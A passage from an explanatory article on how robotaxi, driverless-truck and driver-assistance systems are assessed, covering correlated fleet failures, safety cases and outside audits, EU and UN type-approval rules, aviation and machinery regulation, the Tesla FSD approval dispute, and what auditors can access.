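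### When the whole fleet shares a fault

The usual confidence intervals assume that failures are independent. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but thousands of robotaxis run the same policy and may meet the same unusual situation within hours. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five Waymo cars that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and seven that entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. According to the filing, all 3,871 recalled vehicles have the defect.

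If failures come in groups of seven, 70 of them provide about as much information as ten independent failures, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 32% instead of 12%. Similarly, a million failure-free miles driven on the night of a single storm are closer to one trial of that storm than to a million independent trials. A fleet that has never operated during a citywide power cut has no record of how it performs in one. CBS News reports that robotaxis shut down when such a power cut hit San Francisco.

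### When a remote human helps

Waymo's cars can request information from a person in a remote centre when the software is uncertain, so the crash record measures the policy and these helpers together. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a case from January 12, 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

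This incident happened two months after Waymo installed its school-bus correction. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. A software fix for the car's own reasoning could not have prevented the agent's wrong answer, but a rule that kept the car stationary whenever it detected a stop arm might have prevented the car from acting on that answer.

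Remote helpers can also prevent errors that the policy would have made alone, and crash statistics don't include those errors. Waymo regards remote assistance as part of its design and cites an outside audit of the programme. For passengers, the combined record of the policy and its helpers is the relevant one as long as staffing stays the same. If the fleet grows faster than the remote centre, or the company assigns more cars to each agent, the old record describes a different system. To judge the policy itself, an auditor needs a log of each request for help and what the car would have done without an answer.

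## What assessors and regulators accept

Regulators must decide whether a vehicle may use public roads well before its driving record is long enough to establish a death rate. The evidence at that point consists of simulations, track tests, engineering analyses and a limited number of miles of driving. Developers organize this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), safety cases became a best practice for autonomous vehicles after the UL 4600 standard appeared in 2020.

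### How an assessor reads a safety case

A safety case starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Suppose a developer installs the cruise controller from the earlier examples in a lorry and claims that it never hits the vehicle in front on dry motorways. The supporting claims might be:

- Any controller that obeys a certain braking rule avoids a collision if the brakes deliver at least 5 metres per second squared (a proof).
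- The network obeys the rule at every gap and speed (a verifier's result).
- The brakes deliver that much on dry asphalt with a full load (track measurements).
- The radar is never wrong by more than the margin in the rule (sensor trials).
- The lorry runs the same software that the verifier analysed (release records).

The assessor first checks whether the main claim would follow if all five supporting claims were true. It would not here, because the proof assumed the vehicle in front keeps a constant speed, and no claim covers what happens when it brakes. The assessor then checks the evidence for each claim. For example, brake measurements from an empty lorry would not support the third claim. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes the same order and tests the argument by comparing it with safety cases that experts have already reviewed.

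Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, such as internal audits showing that staff followed the company's procedures. Process evidence makes it less likely that someone left out bad results. It reveals little about the learned policy, since a team can follow every procedure and still train a network that fails in low sun.

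Assessors rarely read everything. Aurora's safety case contains hundreds of claims, according to Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101*. If a case has 500 claims and ten have inadequate evidence, an assessor who checks 50 at random has about a 35% chance of picking none of the ten. If only one claim is inadequate, the chance of missing it is 90%, and one false claim can be enough to break the argument. An assessor can improve on these odds by choosing the claims that would have the worst consequences if false, provided those consequences are clear beforehand.

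### The review of Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora runs driverless trucks in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, while expanding its network, it hired Edge Case, a safety-engineering firm in Pittsburgh, to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It used, among other criteria, safety elements from the US regulator NHTSA, UL 4600, and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. It found the case well structured, in line with good industry practice and actively maintained, and it confirmed that evidence backed Aurora's claims.

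These findings concern the safety case, and support claims about the trucks only as far as the sampled evidence does. The announcement includes no crash rate, test drives by the reviewers or analysis of the networks. It also omits the number of claims sampled and a list of what the reviewers left out, so an outsider can't work out how likely the reviewers were to miss a weak claim.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on the board of Edge Case. Edge Case disclosed this and states that Urmson does not select projects or review or influence reports. If that is accurate, it rules out direct interference, but Edge Case's managers still had to assess a company run by one of their own directors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but that profession's independence rules would hardly permit such a link.

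Wagner and Carlan developed their safety-case template at Edge Case. Torc (2025), another developer of driverless trucks, announced that Edge Case would assess its safety case for consistency with that template, among other guidance. A shared template saves work and makes omissions easier to spot, but if the template omits a hazard, every safety case that follows it may omit it too.

An earlier audit shows that approval of a programme guarantees little about individual decisions. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited both its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Two months later, in the school-bus incident in Austin, a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. The audit may still have been sound, since TÜV SÜD had compared the programme with industry standards and best practices. Such a comparison can establish that agents receive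 training, but it doesn't measure how often they answer wrongly.

### What the European Union tests before approval

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a car park. Manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes the first step towards lifting that cap, but only for automated parking, for which it also adds technical requirements.

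An approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the manufacturer's description of the system, its hazard analysis and its test results. It makes spot checks to confirm that the safety argument is logical and that the manufacturer has done what the documents describe. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the product, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, the authority also assesses the simulator's credibility, and ISO now has a common procedure for doing so.

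The authority never accepts simulation alone. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they fit the vehicle's operational design domain. These include five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or harder, and roadworks marked by signs and cones. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature. It also injects false signals to imitate the failure of individual components.

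The rule for a vehicle that cuts in is exact enough to write as a formula. If v is the closing speed, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

For a car with seated and belted passengers, β is a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

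A reachability tool could use this rule as its specification, but the authority checks compliance by driving a selection of cases. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle remains under safe control. A proof would be one way to do this, but the regulation does not require one for the vehicle or any learned component in it.

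The regulation requires a list of all input variables, with the working range of each and a description of how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is the closest it comes to examining the inside of the policy. For a radar that measures a gap, an engineer could describe the effect with a graph. For a camera that delivers six million numbers per frame, the description can hardly be more than a general statement, such as that the images are used to detect pedestrians. Assessors must know the standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without any fault, but the regulation does not list a qualification in machine learning.

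Testing cannot establish that a vehicle meets the numerical target. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, which at 25 miles per hour is a little over a third of the US human rate used earlier. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day. Manufacturers may use other measures, and before approval they have to, because no new vehicle has such a record.

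### Checks that continue after sale

The manufacturer must notify authorities without delay of any crash that injures someone seriously enough to need medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. It has one month to report certain other events that need a remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Once a year it must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. The vehicle has to record which software version was running at each event, so that investigators can distinguish events before an update from those after it.

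*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes this regulation as a response to machines that no laboratory can fully inspect. Regulators limit where the vehicle may drive, test its overall behaviour in scenarios rather than how particular components work, and allow part of the checking to happen on public roads and after sale. In Eriksson's view, approval therefore never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment with no end date.

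The regulation supports the first part of this claim. It requires tests of the whole vehicle and yearly reports, and it leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The word "experiment" is more open to dispute. If a machine's acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, the only options are to gather the evidence in use or keep the machine off the road, and the cap of 1,500 registrations limits how many people are exposed to the risk in the meantime. But pedestrians did not agree to take part, and the reports go to the authorities.

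### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, one for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and another that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. UN News (2026) lists the main duties: an audited safety management system for the whole life cycle, credible test environments, a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring after deployment.

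The UN rules on automated driving require a system to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, but the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The rules do not require a proof about the learned component.

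Leaving out fixed tests prevents developers from tuning a policy to a known list, but it also makes the outcome depend on which authority does the assessment. Two authorities with different expertise could reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and under the treaty behind the first text, countries recognise each other's approvals.

That text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Work on a second phase has begun. In October, the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan in case a whole fleet fails at once (GlobalAutoRegs), a hazard that several of Waymo's recalls illustrate. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance, which remains voluntary and may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July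 2027.

### Aviation and machinery

In conventional aviation software, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They can't trace requirements to the weights of a neural network in this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that the training and test data cover it, control the training process, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to meet some of the objectives, such as showing that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output.

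EASA's guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning, so it excludes many of the control policies studied in verification research. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn the guidance into detailed specifications. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and its first edition is meant for models that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service.

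Of the sectors compared here, aviation comes closest to requiring formal evidence, though it has no general rule that every learned component needs a proof. A 2011 supplement to its software standard lets applicants replace some tests with formal analysis. Some aviation systems also have few enough inputs to make proofs possible. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has only five physical inputs and a table to compare it with, so an authority could reasonably demand a check of every entry in the table.

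This advantage depends on the type of input and is lost when the input is camera images. In 2020 EASA and the company Daedalean studied a network that finds a runway in such images. The evidence for a network of this kind has to rest largely on the quality of the data and on statistical estimates of how well the results carry over to new images, much as it does for a car.

Factory robots and other machines come under the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also enable recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but none of these requirements includes a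 proof.

Whether outside assessment is required depends on what the learned part does. A network that decides when a robot must stop for a person performs a safety function and falls under the rule, but one that only chooses how to grasp a part, while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm, does not. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to put a simple run-time filter between the policy and the motors, which also suits the auditor. It is not entirely clear whether the term "self-evolving" covers networks that stop learning before sale, as most do. A narrow reading would exempt them, although their weights are just as hard to check.

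### The dispute over Tesla's approval

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave provisional approval to FSD Supervised, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and remains responsible, so the rules for fully automated vehicles don't apply. RDW used an EU procedure for new technology that allowed it to approve the system for the Netherlands and other countries to recognise the decision. By the end of June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026). Finland's agency was still making its own assessment, taking Finnish conditions into account (Traficom, 2026).

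RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* defends the decision by citing more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself. RDW also compared European data from test vehicles with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. RDW says that testing on its track and on public roads took more than a year and a half, and that correct use of the system contributes to road safety.

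ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to do more than even the forthcoming UN rules on driver assistance foresee. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticises leaving a possible EU-wide decision to a committee that meets in private. The council's director asked ministers to wait for open deliberation and "credible safety evidence from Dutch roads" (Avenoso, in *ETSC Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*). Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) describes emails in which some regulators also questioned Tesla's stated safety benefits.

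The test runs are too few to show that the system is as safe as an ordinary driver. Even if all 1,000 had gone perfectly, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about one in 330 runs, and ordinary drivers crash far less often than that. The comparison between cars could be stronger evidence, but only if the roads and drivers were similar. If trained testers supervised the system while ordinary owners drove the other cars, part of any difference would come from who was behind the wheel. To judge this, an outsider would need to know the mileage, the routes and how the drivers were selected.

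The council's request for Dutch evidence is practical, because the Dutch approval generates that evidence and other countries can wait for it. If RDW is right about the benefits, crashes that the system would have prevented will happen while those countries wait. But the benefit of a driver-assistance system depends on whether drivers keep paying attention over months of use, which is difficult to establish in a test programme.

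### An average or a floor

Approval also requires deciding what to measure. Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation that supports crash victims, wants automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than they are in any single operational design domain. Marco Conner, its policy counsel, sets out this rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* and argues that good results in easy conditions must not offset bad ones elsewhere.

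Whether a fleet passes the first half depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's published rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth of the human benchmark, but its rate of injury crashes is more than a sixth of the benchmark for those crashes. Even for serious crashes, the lower end of the interval calculated earlier is an 85% reduction, which means a rate less than seven times lower than the human one.

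Regulators can prevent more injuries by restricting a vehicle where it falls below a safety floor than by judging it on its average alone. The usual argument for the average is that it counts every life equally. A fleet that prevents many deaths in total is worth having even if it does badly somewhere, and a regulator who withholds it allows deaths it would have prevented. But a regulator can also approve the fleet only for the conditions it handles well. Suppose humans cause 3.8 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and an automated fleet causes 0.4 on ordinary roads and 6 in construction zones, which make up 5% of its miles. The fleet easily passes on its average of 0.68, but if humans drove the construction zones instead, the combined rate would fall to 0.57. California imposed this kind of restriction in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways after a year of driverless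 service on them.

Restriction is harder when the bad condition arises during a trip. A car can avoid motorways, but it can't always avoid low sun, and stopping in traffic can be dangerous. The floor also needs separate evidence for each domain. Showing a human-level death rate from records with no deaths would take 275 million miles per domain, or 5.5 billion miles for 20 domains. Injuries are frequent enough to make the test feasible, at about 4 million injury-free miles per domain. Someone must also fix the domains in advance, because a developer who defines them broadly can hide poor performance in one condition behind good performance in others.

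The European Commission's regulation already combines both ideas. The manufacturer has to show that the system does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The overall requirement is weaker than Conner's and the per-scenario requirement is similar, but how convincingly anyone can show that a system meets the per-scenario requirement depends on the scenarios chosen and the data behind them.

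### What an outside auditor gets to see

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some material private. Weights and training methods are expensive to produce, and driving logs contain images of people and places. Publishing the weights could also help someone design a printed patch that misleads the cameras. But *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) argues that Europe's systems for transparency, investigation and public accountability have not kept up with vehicle software. For example, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without published mileage.

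European law separates disclosure to the authority from disclosure to the public. The manufacturer must give the authority a formal documentation package but may keep its confidential hazard and validation analyses, as long as the authority can inspect them, for instance at the manufacturer's offices. After production ends, the authority must keep the package available for at least ten years, and the manufacturer must keep the confidential analyses for ten years. Authorities may also request the data behind the in-service reports. The Machinery Regulation also lets a national authority demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, if the authority gives reasons and needs the code to check compliance. The code for a neural network would be of little use without the weights.

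Private reviewers get what the contract gives them. Edge Case describes its access to Aurora's systems and teams as broad, without mentioning weights. The kind of access sets an upper limit on the evidence an auditor can produce:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Check the argument and the reported results | Finding results that someone left out |
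| Operating logs | Recalculate failure rates, look for repeated errors | Conditions the fleet has not met |
| The policy in a simulator | Search for failures, run random trials, enumerate small input sets | Errors in the simulator |
| The physical machine | Repeat selected tests, compare them with simulation | Estimating the rate of very rare failures |
| Weights and a model of the plant | Attempt proofs, study the network's internal activity | Useful proofs for large camera-based policies |

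Full access to the weights therefore matters most for small controllers, where a verifier can use them to reach a conclusive result. For a large driving network, an auditor would often learn more from complete logs and a simulator that can run scenarios the auditor chooses. A company can grant either kind of access without making the material public, since the auditor can work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement and still publish the methods, the sample size and the failures found.

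With any of these, the auditor has to confirm that the audited version is the one in use. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and software recorded during the audit with one taken from the vehicle would do this without revealing the weights. The comparison has to be repeated after every update. A changed fingerprint shows only that something is different, so the auditor must then find out which earlier results still hold.
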